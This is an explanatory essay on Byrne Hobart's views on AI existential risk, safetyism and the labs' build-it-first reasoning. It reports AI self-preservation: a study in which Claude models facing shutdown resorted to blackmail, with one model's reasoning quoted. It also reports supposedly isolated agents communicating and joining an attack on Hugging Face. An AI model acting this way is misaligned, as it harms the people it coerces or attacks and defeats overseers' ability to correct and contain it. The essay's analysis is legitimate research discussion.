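# Byrne Hobart on AI existential risk and AI safety

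## Who Byrne Hobart is and where he has written about AI risk

Byrne Hobart writes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology, and invests in young companies. He and the writer Tobias Huber wrote *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024), a defense of a certain kind of financial bubble. A short biography at the venture capital firm a16z describes him as a writer, investor and consultant in New York. AI risk is a side subject for him, and he has no systematic theory of it. His views appear in one essay, a passage in the book, a few newsletter issues and several years of podcast conversations.

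Hobart holds an unusual combination of views. He thinks the founders of the leading AI companies were probably sincere when they warned that their own technology could end the world. He has also argued, with Huber, that too much caution about AI is itself a danger. Both views are responses to an older argument and are hard to understand without it.

### The argument for AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war is the familiar example. AI came to be seen as another largely through the rationalists, a loose group of writers around the online forum LessWrong. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued long before ChatGPT that AI could end humanity. The rationalists worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies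 that build the most capable models today, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called "the labs". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

The basic argument is that engineers train AI systems rather than specifying their goals line by line, and training rewards behavior that looks right in the cases the trainers thought to include. A system can therefore end up pursuing something close to what its makers wanted, yet different. In a weak system, this is a bug that someone can fix. But a system far better than people at planning and engineering would have reason to gather resources and resist correction whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and control, and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off or changed its goals. People might be unable to stop such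 a system.

This does not require malice. In the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same point in a passage that appears in the Offline podcast episode *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*: a superhuman machine might not care about us and wipe us out while pursuing another goal. Much of the disagreement is about the middle steps of the argument. Critics doubt that training produces systems with persistent goals of their own, or they expect engineers to test and contain such systems well before they become dangerous. In *Against Safetyism*, Hobart and Huber (2023) side with the critics, and containment is one of their arguments.

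### The Diff and how Hobart reasons

In the description accompanying the audio version of *Strip-Mining the Maybesphere*, Byrne Hobart says his newsletter, The Diff, explores what is "making the future high-variance". Investors use "variance" to mean the spread of possible outcomes, good and bad. They can find variance attractive because a shareholder can lose no more than the stake but may gain many times as much. Existential risk has no such limit on losses. A typical issue has one long essay followed by a handful of short items, and Hobart has written about AI risk in both, alongside gold prices, insurance and food delivery.

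His best-known call came in February 2023, when he wrote that Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their cash, was "technically insolvent". This means that a bank's assets are worth less at current market prices than it owes, even if its accounts show a surplus because they carry bonds at roughly their purchase price. According to Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up*, many of his more than 50,000 subscribers had accounts there or knew people who did. The run on the bank followed soon afterward. The episode made his reputation as an analyst, but it is weak evidence about his judgment of AI, because readers could check his claim against the market prices of the bank's bonds and have no similar way to check claims about a future machine's goals.

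Hobart usually explains an organization's behavior by looking at what the organization gains from it, as in his discussion of rating agencies in the same issue of The Diff. If a regulator sets a standard for ratings and customers trust it, the most profitable choice for a rating agency in the short run is the loosest process that still meets the standard. Hobart describes a small agency that kept giving insurers high marks until just before they defaulted. He thinks regulators cannot eliminate irresponsible behavior in insurance, but can keep it narrow in scope and, ideally, too dull and slow to be worthwhile.

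Hobart also prefers dullness in AI policy. Commenting on the AI Action Plan that the US government published in July 2025, he was surprised that it had won approval both from accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and from people worried about existential risk. He attributed this to the plan making AI less political, which lowered the odds of high-stakes rulemaking in either direction. He noted that good rules for AI are hard to design, which is part of the case that safety advocates make. He expected a "boring and technocratic" process to produce saner rules than one driven by rhetoric meant to swing elections. Someone who greatly feared AI could fully accept this argument, because it is about how to regulate.

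Hobart also often looks for selection effects, the distortions that arise when we see only the cases that some process has let through. The "Maybesphere" in the issue's title is his name for questions that are worth asking and probably have an answer. People write about those questions but seldom write down what everybody knows, so a language model's training data contains less of the obvious than the puzzling, and the model makes mistakes on trick questions with obvious answers. He applies the same reasoning to the people who run the AI labs. In The Diff's *Are the AI Labs Ready for the AI Backlash?*, he writes that they may love the scientific problem, but nobody gets to the top of a big lab without also being reasonably good at raising money and managing a very opinionated workforce.

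Hobart also draws on history, mostly business history. To show how a new technology shifts work and wealth, he cites Andrew Carnegie, who delivered telegrams as a boy, partly because his father could no longer support the family as a handloom weaver. Carnegie later ran steelworks that put many skilled ironworkers out of their jobs. Such comparisons are useful for employment and politics, where there are many past cases, but much less so for extinction. Humanity has no extinction of its own to study, which is a selection effect, since no historian would have survived to record one.

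### His financial interests

Hobart discloses his holdings at the end of the items they relate to. Below the April 2026 essay on the labs, he says he is long Meta and Alphabet, so he gains if their shares rise, and in a later item in the same issue he discloses a position in Nvidia. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Meta trains its own models, and Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry runs on. He also invests in early-stage companies through a firm called Anomaly, focusing on defense, logistics, robotics and energy; TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart* (2025) lists him as a partner there. The newsletter also carries job listings for companies in its network, including, in April 2026, a lab pursuing general intelligence by training models on video and computer use.

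A law that slowed AI development would probably cost Hobart money, so his skepticism about slowing it down is in line with his financial interests. How much this matters is debatable. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the common view that self-interest explains who worries about AI is too glib. He notes that many prominent people who are worried are making large financial sacrifices, sometimes forgoing fortunes they could make building AI, and that those who aren't worried have a far greater interest in staying alive than in getting rich. He attributes the disagreement to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. Hobart also tells readers in his April essay that the labs have left themselves open to a political backlash, which seems an odd thing to write if he wanted to promote the shares.

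### His statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Huber co-wrote only the 2023 essay and the book. Several of the podcast entries below come from The Riff, which Hobart hosted with the investor Erik Torenberg.

- 17 April 2023: Hobart and Huber publish "Against Safetyism" in Pirate Wires, an online magazine on technology and politics. Safetyism is their critical name for an outlook that puts avoiding risk above the gains from progress. The magazine's founder, Mike Solana, added a note granting that concern about AI is reasonable in general and suggesting that safetyism may be the greater danger. Those words are Solana's and not the authors'. RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) carried the opening paragraphs a day later.

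- June 2023: Hobart gives an interview to the New Frontier podcast.

- 21 November 2023: Hobart and Torenberg discuss the crisis at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had just removed Altman as chief executive. The removal was brief, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) notes, but the two were talking before anyone knew that. The chapter list of The Riff's *Sam Altman, the Microsoft Bull Case, and AI Live Players* (2023) includes OpenAI's unusual governance, the board's silence about its reasons, and the question whether effective altruism was behind the move. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much work on AI safety. Another chapter explains why Hobart was "long on Microsoft", then OpenAI's largest backer. What appears to be the same conversation came out three days later as Upstream's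 *Byrne Hobart on Sam Altman, Meta vs Google, and Effective Altruism* (2023).

- 30 May and 13 June 2024: two episodes touch on AI's dangers and prospects, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast "The Riff"*. The May episode has a segment against trusting dystopian science fiction. In June the hosts took up how to invest if AGI is near, along with *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it was.

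- 19 November 2024: Stripe Press publishes *Boom*. On page 13, in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2025) reproduces, Hobart and Huber write that the obsession with alignment could become an existential risk itself.

- 6 February 2025: Hobart presents the book's case for bubbles in *How Bubbles Power Breakthroughs* (2025), a podcast interview that sets generative AI beside the Manhattan Project and the Apollo missions as a sudden technological leap.

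- 25 March 2025: in The Riff's *Hidden X-Risk, Network Effects of Elon's Empire, and American Hegemony* (2025), Hobart separates a "hot apocalypse", such as nuclear war, from a "cold" one in which society gradually stops working. The occasion was Dustin Moskovitz's departure from the software company Asana, which the hosts thought might have to do with fears about AI. The cold kind matters for reading Hobart, since it makes room for decline and stagnation among the catastrophes worth preventing.

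- Summer 2025: Hobart comments in The Diff on the US AI Action Plan.

- 19 November 2025: in an interview with the technology show TBPN, Hobart defends the AI boom as a way of coordinating investment. The danger he stresses, in the summary by TBPN Digest, is that big investors might abandon AI after a crash and bring progress to a halt.

- April 2026: Hobart devotes the lead essay of The Diff to the founders' fears and the public's reaction to them. He puts no number on the chance of a catastrophe.

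Hobart's sharpest language about AI safety comes from his work with Huber. In *Boom*, they call the ideology of safetyism "a civilizational danger". Hobart's solo writing in 2025 and 2026 is milder. He recommends an analysis of the Action Plan by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist circle, and credits people at the labs with the best-informed criticism of their own industry. Huber may account for some of the difference. He wrote a doctoral thesis on the role of imitation in speculation on new technologies, and Arena Magazine attributes the book's more theoretical bent to him. But the joint texts are also earlier, so Hobart may have changed his mind, or he may use stronger language in a manifesto against caution than in a newsletter that people read for investment ideas.

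## The argument that too much caution about AI is itself dangerous

Other writers also used the word "safetyism", in slightly different senses. National Review uses it to describe how, in a society that values safety above everything, people learn that claiming to be unsafe is a good way to gain power over institutions, and officials grow afraid to make decisions. Works in Progress' *Anti-Growth Safetyism* uses it for a kind of self-protection that hinders economic growth and has little to do with safety. Hobart and Huber apply it to people who would hold back AI for fear of what it might do.

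Ordinary safety engineering differs from safetyism. Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress at The Roots of Progress, explains the difference with nuclear power. He praises the containment structures that engineers built around reactors, which are part of the reason nobody died in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He objects to the licensing system, in which officials had to approve each plant but had no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. By the same standard, a researcher who trains a model not to deceive its users is doing engineering, while an official who won't license any model until its maker has proved it harmless is much closer to safetyism. Hobart and Huber's phrase "obsession with alignment" could cover both, and this causes much of the trouble with their argument.

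### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument of the 2023 essay and the book goes like this:

1. The scenarios in which AI destroys humanity rest on doubtful assumptions.
2. Excessive caution has held back valuable technologies before.
3. A civilization that stops making progress is in danger.
4. An obsession with alignment could therefore become an existential risk itself, by slowing AI down.

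For the second step, the page of *Boom* that Cafe Hayek reproduces gives three examples: nuclear energy, fracking and space exploration. Nuclear energy is a good one, and Crawford uses it too. Fracking is a strange choice because it succeeded. Hobart and Huber give it a whole chapter among the great breakthroughs of the past century, and American Affairs' *It's So Over, We're So Back* lists it among the bubbles that they consider good. Hobart and Huber complain that opponents of fracking count some carbon dioxide emissions and ignore others. That may be fair, but those opponents did not stop the American drilling boom. The critics of space exploration, as the book describes them, call it escapism and want to spend the money on problems on Earth, which is not an argument about safety.

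That leaves nuclear power as the one strong case. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but unlike an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, it leaves the rest of the world able to learn from it. So even someone who thinks regulators were far too strict with nuclear power could want them to be strict with a technology that might kill everyone.

The book is most dramatic at the third step. "Only innovation-accelerating bubbles can prevent the apocalypse," Hobart and Huber write, and they call stagnation a choice. They blame it on "a rise in societal risk intolerance," as quoted in American Affairs. In Frontier's *Masters of Boom*, an interview with both authors, Hobart gives a partly demographic explanation: as a larger share of voters have already done reasonably well in life, politics turns more toward limiting risk. Huber, not Hobart, says in that interview that the biggest risk for civilization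 is taking too few risks. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further in a blurb for the book, calling too little progress a greater danger to humanity than misaligned superintelligence.

Slow growth is bad for the people who live through it, but it is an existential risk only if it is permanent or leaves humanity without a technology it needs to survive another danger, such as an engineered pandemic. Hobart's later idea of a "cold apocalypse" fits the permanent version. *Boom* is about how to end stagnation, so its authors presumably don't think today's stagnation is permanent yet.

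Despite the talk of apocalypse, Hobart and Huber conclude only that alignment "could" become an existential risk "by inhibiting accelerated progress in the field". This criticism would not apply to alignment work that doesn't slow progress. The idea predates the book by at least 17 months. New Frontier's 2023 podcast episode *Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber on the Future of AI* had "the Existential Risk of Safetyism" in its full title, and its topics included whether AI will kill us and what an AI ban would do to civilization.

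This argument works better against a ban than against alignment research. Michael Nielsen worries in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. This is plausible because a model that reliably does what its users want is easier to sell. If Nielsen is right, an obsession with alignment may be dangerous, but for the opposite reason to the one *Boom* gives.

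### Does the case for AI risk need the four assumptions?

*Against Safetyism*, which RealClearBooks carried, sets out the doubtful assumptions of the first step in its opening. It begins with two thought experiments, the paperclip maximizer and Roko's basilisk, a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. The basilisk is notorious online, but the main argument for AI risk doesn't use it. Hobart and Huber then say that such scenarios often assume that safety measures can't be built into AI systems, that AI can't be contained, that a future AGI is subject to natural selection, and that a superintelligence will invariably turn evil.

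Critics of AI safety first have to reconstruct the argument they want to answer. As Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that the whole AI safety community accepts. But Hobart and Huber's reconstruction is much easier to refute than the version most safety researchers would defend.

Many of the people who worry most about AI work on alignment, which they would have no reason to do if they believed that safety can't be built in. They make the weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to build safety reliably into a system far more capable than its makers, and that someone may build such a system anyway.

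Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence on this in *Teaching Claude Why*, which studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong. In one, a model reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

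The researchers' method matters more than the score. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate of misbehavior fell surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%. They then tried conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior.

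So engineers can build in some safety, and it can carry over to situations quite unlike those in training. This is good evidence against the strong form of the assumption, and it supports Hobart and Huber's optimism. The same work shows that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is an unsolved problem, and that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

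The evidence on containment has gone against Hobart and Huber. Here too the argument for AI risk needs much less than they say it does. It requires only that containment sometimes fails, or that people don't seriously try it. The second is quite likely, because a model that can't reach email, code or the internet is not much use as an assistant. METR, an outside evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that the labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Nobody can now cite containment as a safeguard that the labs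 already have, though these failures don't prove that containment is impossible, and better engineering may well fix them.

The assumption about natural selection is the least necessary of the four. One argument does use something like it. Companies keep the models that do well and drop the others, so traits that help a model survive this process will spread even if nobody wants them. But the basic case for AI risk doesn't require selection among AIs. It relies on instrumental convergence, the researchers' name for the way almost any goal makes resources and survival useful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Dial of Progress* called this "the one foundational assumption around AI risk", but thought that AI systems lacked the property and gave this as the biggest argument against slowing AI down. This is a much better objection than any on Hobart and Huber's list, because without instrumental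 convergence most of the case for AI risk fails.

The blackmail tests are relevant to this, and to the assumption that a superintelligence will turn evil. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. Its instructions had given it the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so and that it had to prevent this, though it noted that its plan could count as blackmail. Its reasoning shows no hatred and no wish to rule anybody. The goal was harmless, and the harm came from what the model was prepared to do for it. The paperclip maximizer illustrates the same point, so it is odd to find it in an essay that accuses the other side of expecting evil machines.

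This does not prove instrumental convergence, though. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so in these unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text. In their view, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. They suspect that its expectations about AI came largely from science fiction. Adding stories about well-behaved AIs to a set of documents about Claude's intended character helped them reduce the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Hobart and Huber dismiss the doomsday scenarios as science fiction, but such stories seem able to influence how a real system behaves, whether or not they are accurate predictions.

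Some prominent people have indeed talked about AI as if it were a devil, and Hobart and Huber's essay opens with Elon Musk's remark that "we're summoning the demon". But even completely refuting the rogue-AI story would leave other dangers. Nielsen thinks the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He argues that people who find a rogue AI implausible often mistakenly dismiss the whole risk. Crawford gives a more mundane example in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. If AI controls planes, power plants and financial markets, simple software bugs could cause disasters.

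### The replies of Toner and Crawford

Helen Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, objects to the label. Toner sat on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in 2023, and she denies that the removal was a safetyist plot. She says the AI safety advocates she knows are early adopters of technology and enthusiastic about the industrial revolution. They also like to reason in expected values, weighing each outcome by its probability, and are happy to make bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, say effective altruism and the progress movement came from the same milieu, "California techies crossed with wonky economists". Hobart's later view that the labs' founders sincerely fear what they are building fits these accounts better than the idea that safety advocates are enemies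 of technology.

*Boom* takes the less calculating side in this dispute. The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?* quotes Hobart and his co-author describing the mindset behind a great project as one of "excess, exuberance, and irrationality", which they contrast with cost-benefit analysis. In the Frontier interview, Hobart advises readers to focus on the potential for outsized rewards rather than fixate on risks. That is sensible advice for a portfolio of start-ups, where one success can pay for many failures. A safety advocate can accept it there and still refuse a bet if losing it could leave humanity no chance to recover.

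Toner concedes, however, that some AI safety proposals clearly favor "stasis" over "dynamism". She takes these terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, in which stasis means putting stability and control first, and dynamism means a world of constant experiment and competition. Toner's main example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about inventions so destructive that civilization could survive them only with real-time surveillance of everyone. She also criticizes the old assumption that it would be better to have very few leading AI projects, and the brief campaign in 2023 to make labs get a license before training the most advanced models.

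This is close to what Hobart and Huber wanted. The first chapter of their book is titled "The Ideology of Stasis". But Toner adds that AI can threaten dynamism too, a point they leave out. A world where AI makes the decisions and humans are dead or powerless would not be dynamic in any sense worth having, however much its machines invented. She thinks people should be able to criticize bad remedies and still take the problem seriously.

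Crawford comes from the progress side and thinks safetyism versus anti-safetyism is a false choice. He sees safety as one of the achievements of progress. Early cars had no seat belts, and many technicians lost hands to radiation from early X-ray machines, which had no shielding. Over time people learned to test first. Crawford considers this a real improvement, though he also thinks concern for safety has become an obsession that has delayed medical treatments. He says opponents of a technology can misuse safety arguments, as they did with the first railways, when one critic thought eighteen miles an hour was far too fast. He wants supporters of progress to respond by identifying the risks of AI and solving them.

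Most people on either side could agree with that, which is also its weakness. A reader replying to the LessWrong version of *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* pointed out that the right approach depends on how hard the problem is. If mistakes are mild, developers can fix problems as they go. If the obvious safety measures fail for subtle reasons and a single mistake could doom everyone, the solution might be to halt AI until someone has worked out how to build it safely. Crawford's examples all come from technologies where people could learn from accidents. Hobart and Huber's argument also depends on people being able to learn from accidents with AI, but none of their four assumptions covers this.

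### What a delay would have to cost

Some invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that building advanced AI now carries a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and that waiting ten years would cut this to 3%. Waiting would lower that risk by 2 percentage points, but it would also mean ten years without AI's help against other existential risks, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If that help would have reduced those risks by 0.2 percentage points a year, the loss over ten years is also 2 points, and delay breaks even. If it would have reduced them by more, delay makes humanity less safe, as Hobart and Huber suspect.

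AI can't remove more risk than there is, so for it to reduce the other existential risks by 0.2 percentage points a year, they must add up to at least that much, or about 18% over a century. If AI could remove only half of that risk, the total would have to be twice as large, which means roughly a one in three chance of catastrophe within a hundred years. Some people think the world is that dangerous, but that position would be awkward for Hobart and Huber, who complain on the same page of *Boom* that society has developed "an obsession with existential risks".

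They could defend their view better in two ways. First, they could doubt that waiting would reduce the danger by as much as 2 percentage points. Kutasov and colleagues could run their experiments only because models like Claude Sonnet 4 existed. Researchers who stopped too early would have had nothing comparable to test, and would have learned much less from the extra years. If ten years of delay reduced the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, AI's help would need to be worth just 0.05 points a year to cancel out the benefit of waiting.

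The other is to doubt that the delay would end on time. If never getting advanced AI would itself be a permanent and drastic loss for humanity, then with the original numbers, a chance of about 2% that a ten-year pause becomes permanent is enough to cancel its benefit, even if AI would not have helped against other risks. The nuclear power example helps Hobart and Huber most here, because it is about rules that outlast the reasons for them. Crawford similarly fears that an agency with the power to approve every AI system could stall progress for decades. He prefers the US government's approach to self-driving cars, which has let companies develop and deploy them cautiously, a step at a time.

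## Why people who fear AI build it, and how the public responds

In 2023 Hobart and Huber described fear of AI as holding the technology back. By April 2026 Hobart was writing about how much that fear had helped get it built. "Are the AI Labs Ready for the AI Backlash?", his lead essay in The Diff that month, begins by noting that, oddly, most people who joined the industry early thought their product could end the world. They also thought that somebody would certainly build it, so humanity's only hope was for them to build it first. The rest of the essay is about the political damage to a company from having said this in public.

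### The build-it-first argument

Hobart finds this so unusual that he has to invent a parallel, in which John D. Rockefeller works out that burning oil will heat the planet and founds Standard Oil for that reason. His monopoly would charge more, so people would burn less oil and the world would gain time to find alternatives. Monopolists usually do sell less, at higher prices, than competing firms would, so a careful person could sensibly want to control a dangerous product, as long as the control is real.

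The labs don't have that kind of control. They compete with one another and with cheap Chinese models, which pushes their prices down. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Anthropic's Claude, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's Codex. A Rockefeller who wanted people to burn less oil would not sell it at a fortieth of the list price. Climate damage also grows with each barrel burned, so selling fewer always helps a little, whereas a single AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

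Hobart's other comparison is with computer security. People who worry about botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely, often to send spam, build defenses against them. They don't rush to build the world's biggest botnet before a worse spammer does. The labs therefore have a lot to explain, because people who fear something normally work against it. But AI has many honest uses, while a botnet has none. Safety researchers also need capable models to experiment on, whereas a security expert can study a criminal's botnet without owning one. The case for building first also depends on what the first builder gains. Building the first botnet might be defensible if it could lock every vulnerable device against later ones. Nobody knows whether the first lab to build a very powerful AI could protect the world from the second.

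The build-it-first argument works only if somebody else would build dangerous AI anyway, and the people making the argument are more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. Being ahead must also let them act on that care, for instance by using part of their lead for testing, and their arrival must not add more danger by making everyone hurry than their care removes. Suppose a careful leader would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and a new lab raises the chance of having such a leader by 25 percentage points. The lab then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the extra competition adds two points, the lab raises the risk by one point overall, even if its founders are careful.

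Some people in the safety community think this is what happened. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei wanted the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a model trained on a few dozen counted as large. In January 2020 he and several colleagues also published their "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves with more data, computing power and size. Competitors could use them as a guide to improving their own models.

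The charge is serious because the competitors were not close behind. Hao reports that Google's leaders did not fully commit to large models until ChatGPT appeared, and that Chinese companies started to spend heavily only after that. People who called dangerous AI inevitable may have brought it forward by years. Hao's reporting is much weaker evidence that nobody would ever have built it, because Google had already invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and any company that turned it into a popular product would have started the same rush. A defender of the founders has to argue that something good came from losing those years, such as a safety-minded company among the leaders and the research it publishes. The founders' argument also tends to create more labs. Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously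 enough, and anyone who distrusts Anthropic can reason the same way.

The dispute resurfaced in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected some of the reactions. The journalist Sigal Samuel thought game theory was making a huge gamble look sophisticated, and compared it to Russian roulette. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, conceded that a lab can't pause alone for long, but said that someone doing a very dangerous thing should stop even if others carry on. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that safety advocates remain split between those who want to persuade developers to stop advancing and those who want to keep the most responsible developers in front.

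### Whether the founders mean it

Hobart thinks the AI labs' founders were probably completely earnest in their warnings. His main evidence is that the labs were talking about catastrophe long before reporters or politicians paid attention. He grants that the founders also have the usual motives of successful tech founders, including curiosity, power and money. He thinks their warnings make sense if they expect AI to do more good than harm but to hurt some groups badly, because the warnings would give governments time to prepare.

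The timing is good evidence that the warnings didn't begin as publicity aimed at the general public. But the labs had an audience before the press began covering them. When Anthropic started, prominent people in the safety community recommended that engineers apply there, and wealthy sympathizers invested.

Hobart explains why a lab might keep warning about AI's dangers regardless of what its leaders believe. Once one lab talks about the dangers, a competitor that plays them down sounds less serious, or seems to expect less of its own models, since a machine that could never hurt anybody is presumably not very powerful. So a later lab's warning reveals less about its founders' beliefs than the first lab's did.

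The people who run AI labs are also a selected group. They had to be good at raising money, and anyone frightened enough by the danger to stay away is not among them. Those who remain are persuasive and believe both in the danger and in their own ability to handle it. They may be sincere, but they are a poor sample of informed opinion.

The cynics' best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In spring 2026 the company announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, largely because of its hacking abilities. Two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails. When the US government restricted both models, apparently because someone had found a way around those guardrails, Anthropic objected. It had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days, and had planned to secretly make Fable worse at helping people develop competing models, though it soon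 dropped the secrecy. Anthropic gave safety as the reason for both policies, but both were also good for business. Stratechery sympathizes with the cynics but still concludes that Anthropic believes what it says. It finds that sincerity worrying, because people convinced of their good intentions can justify a great deal.

A more specific suspicion is that the labs want regulation to protect them from competition. Big companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than small ones. Free models that imitate the labs' own, mostly Chinese, are a serious commercial threat to the labs, and strict rules for such models would remove much of that threat. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has talked of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the latest alarm was a coordinated campaign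 linked to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

Trump raised almost the opposite objection that week, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, as Stan reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but it counts in the founders' favor, because a company looking for protection would ask for rules that ruin someone else.

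Political spending is harder to fake than speeches, so it is better evidence of what AI labs and their investors want. Before a June 2026 congressional primary in New York, super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with ties to OpenAI's investors attacked Alex Bores, a candidate who favored AI regulation. Other super PACs, with Anthropic's backing, defended him. The two sides spent more than $15 million on messages about him, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. The labs are evidently not running a joint campaign for protective rules. Anthropic's spending supports Hobart's view that its founders mean what they say. The evidence on OpenAI fits that view less well, because investors in the company fought the kind of law that OpenAI seemed to call for in its warnings.

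### Hobart's political argument

The warnings help the labs' opponents, whether or not they are sincere. Hobart writes in The Diff that anyone who wants material against a lab can listen to its leaders' latest podcast appearance and hear that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. He calls this "pathological honesty".

AI companies can't easily answer by promising growth. Almost everyone likes growth, so a politician who promises it doesn't stand out. Growth excites 51% of voters against the other 49% only if it comes with a giveaway to one side or is somehow bad for the other. Hobart considered AI "politically homeless", since the left could dislike it for its big companies and the right for its "polyamorous vegan nerds". He therefore saw an opening for people to invent left-wing and right-wing ways of disliking AI, even though polls at the time showed that slightly more people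 liked it than disliked it.

He also argues that if it is worth paying someone $5 million a year to automate jobs, there must be many jobs to automate. At $50,000 each, it takes at least a hundred jobs just to cover that salary, and a hundred workers have more votes than one engineer. But small groups with a lot at stake often beat large ones in politics, because each member has more reason to pay for lobbying. The hundred workers also have to realize that their jobs are at risk, and the labs' own forecasts make that easier.

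The labs would have liked politicians to prepare for an economy in which output rises and wages fall. Suppose output grows from 100 to 110 while wages drop from 60 to 50. Profits then rise from 40 to 60, and somebody has to buy the extra output even though workers have less to spend. Companies could fill the gap by investing their profits in new buildings and machines. If they put the money into safe assets instead, Hobart argues, only deficit spending can prevent a deflationary collapse, in which prices and production fall together. The alternative is to tax the profits heavily and redistribute them.

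Hobart says these two solutions are basically the same, because in both AI companies send enormous sums to the Treasury, and the only difference is whether they get to or have to. This is right about spending in a given year, but government bonds, unlike taxes, are later repaid with interest. The left and right would probably fight about that difference. Some of the profits are also hypothetical so far. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a profits tax would have collected nothing from it.

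Hobart says the internet had an easier time than AI because Congress acted early. It passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the mid-1980s and laws against online piracy in the late 1990s, about a decade before half the population had broadband. Many big questions were therefore settled before travel agents and video rental clerks started losing their jobs. The AI labs were short of talent and computing power, and regulation seemed a distant problem. Politicians ignored AI's likely effects until voters began to worry. Hobart still hoped for a bland, technocratic approach in 2025, but he now thinks it is too late for one.

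One weakness of the comparison is that none of those laws helped travel agents. They dealt with privacy, hacking and copying, and the laws against copying did not stop Napster from making music piracy common by 2000. An early AI law of the same kind might have established who is liable for a model's mistakes without reducing the anger about jobs.

### The test in autumn 2026

The midterm elections on November 3, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, were the first big test of Hobart's forecast. The left-wing campaign against AI was visible in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, where Democrats ran ads against tech or data centers, according to figures quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) recounts how Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. One ad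 in Montana showed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, warning that AI might cause human extinction. The ad closely fits Hobart's point that insiders supply the material for such campaigns.

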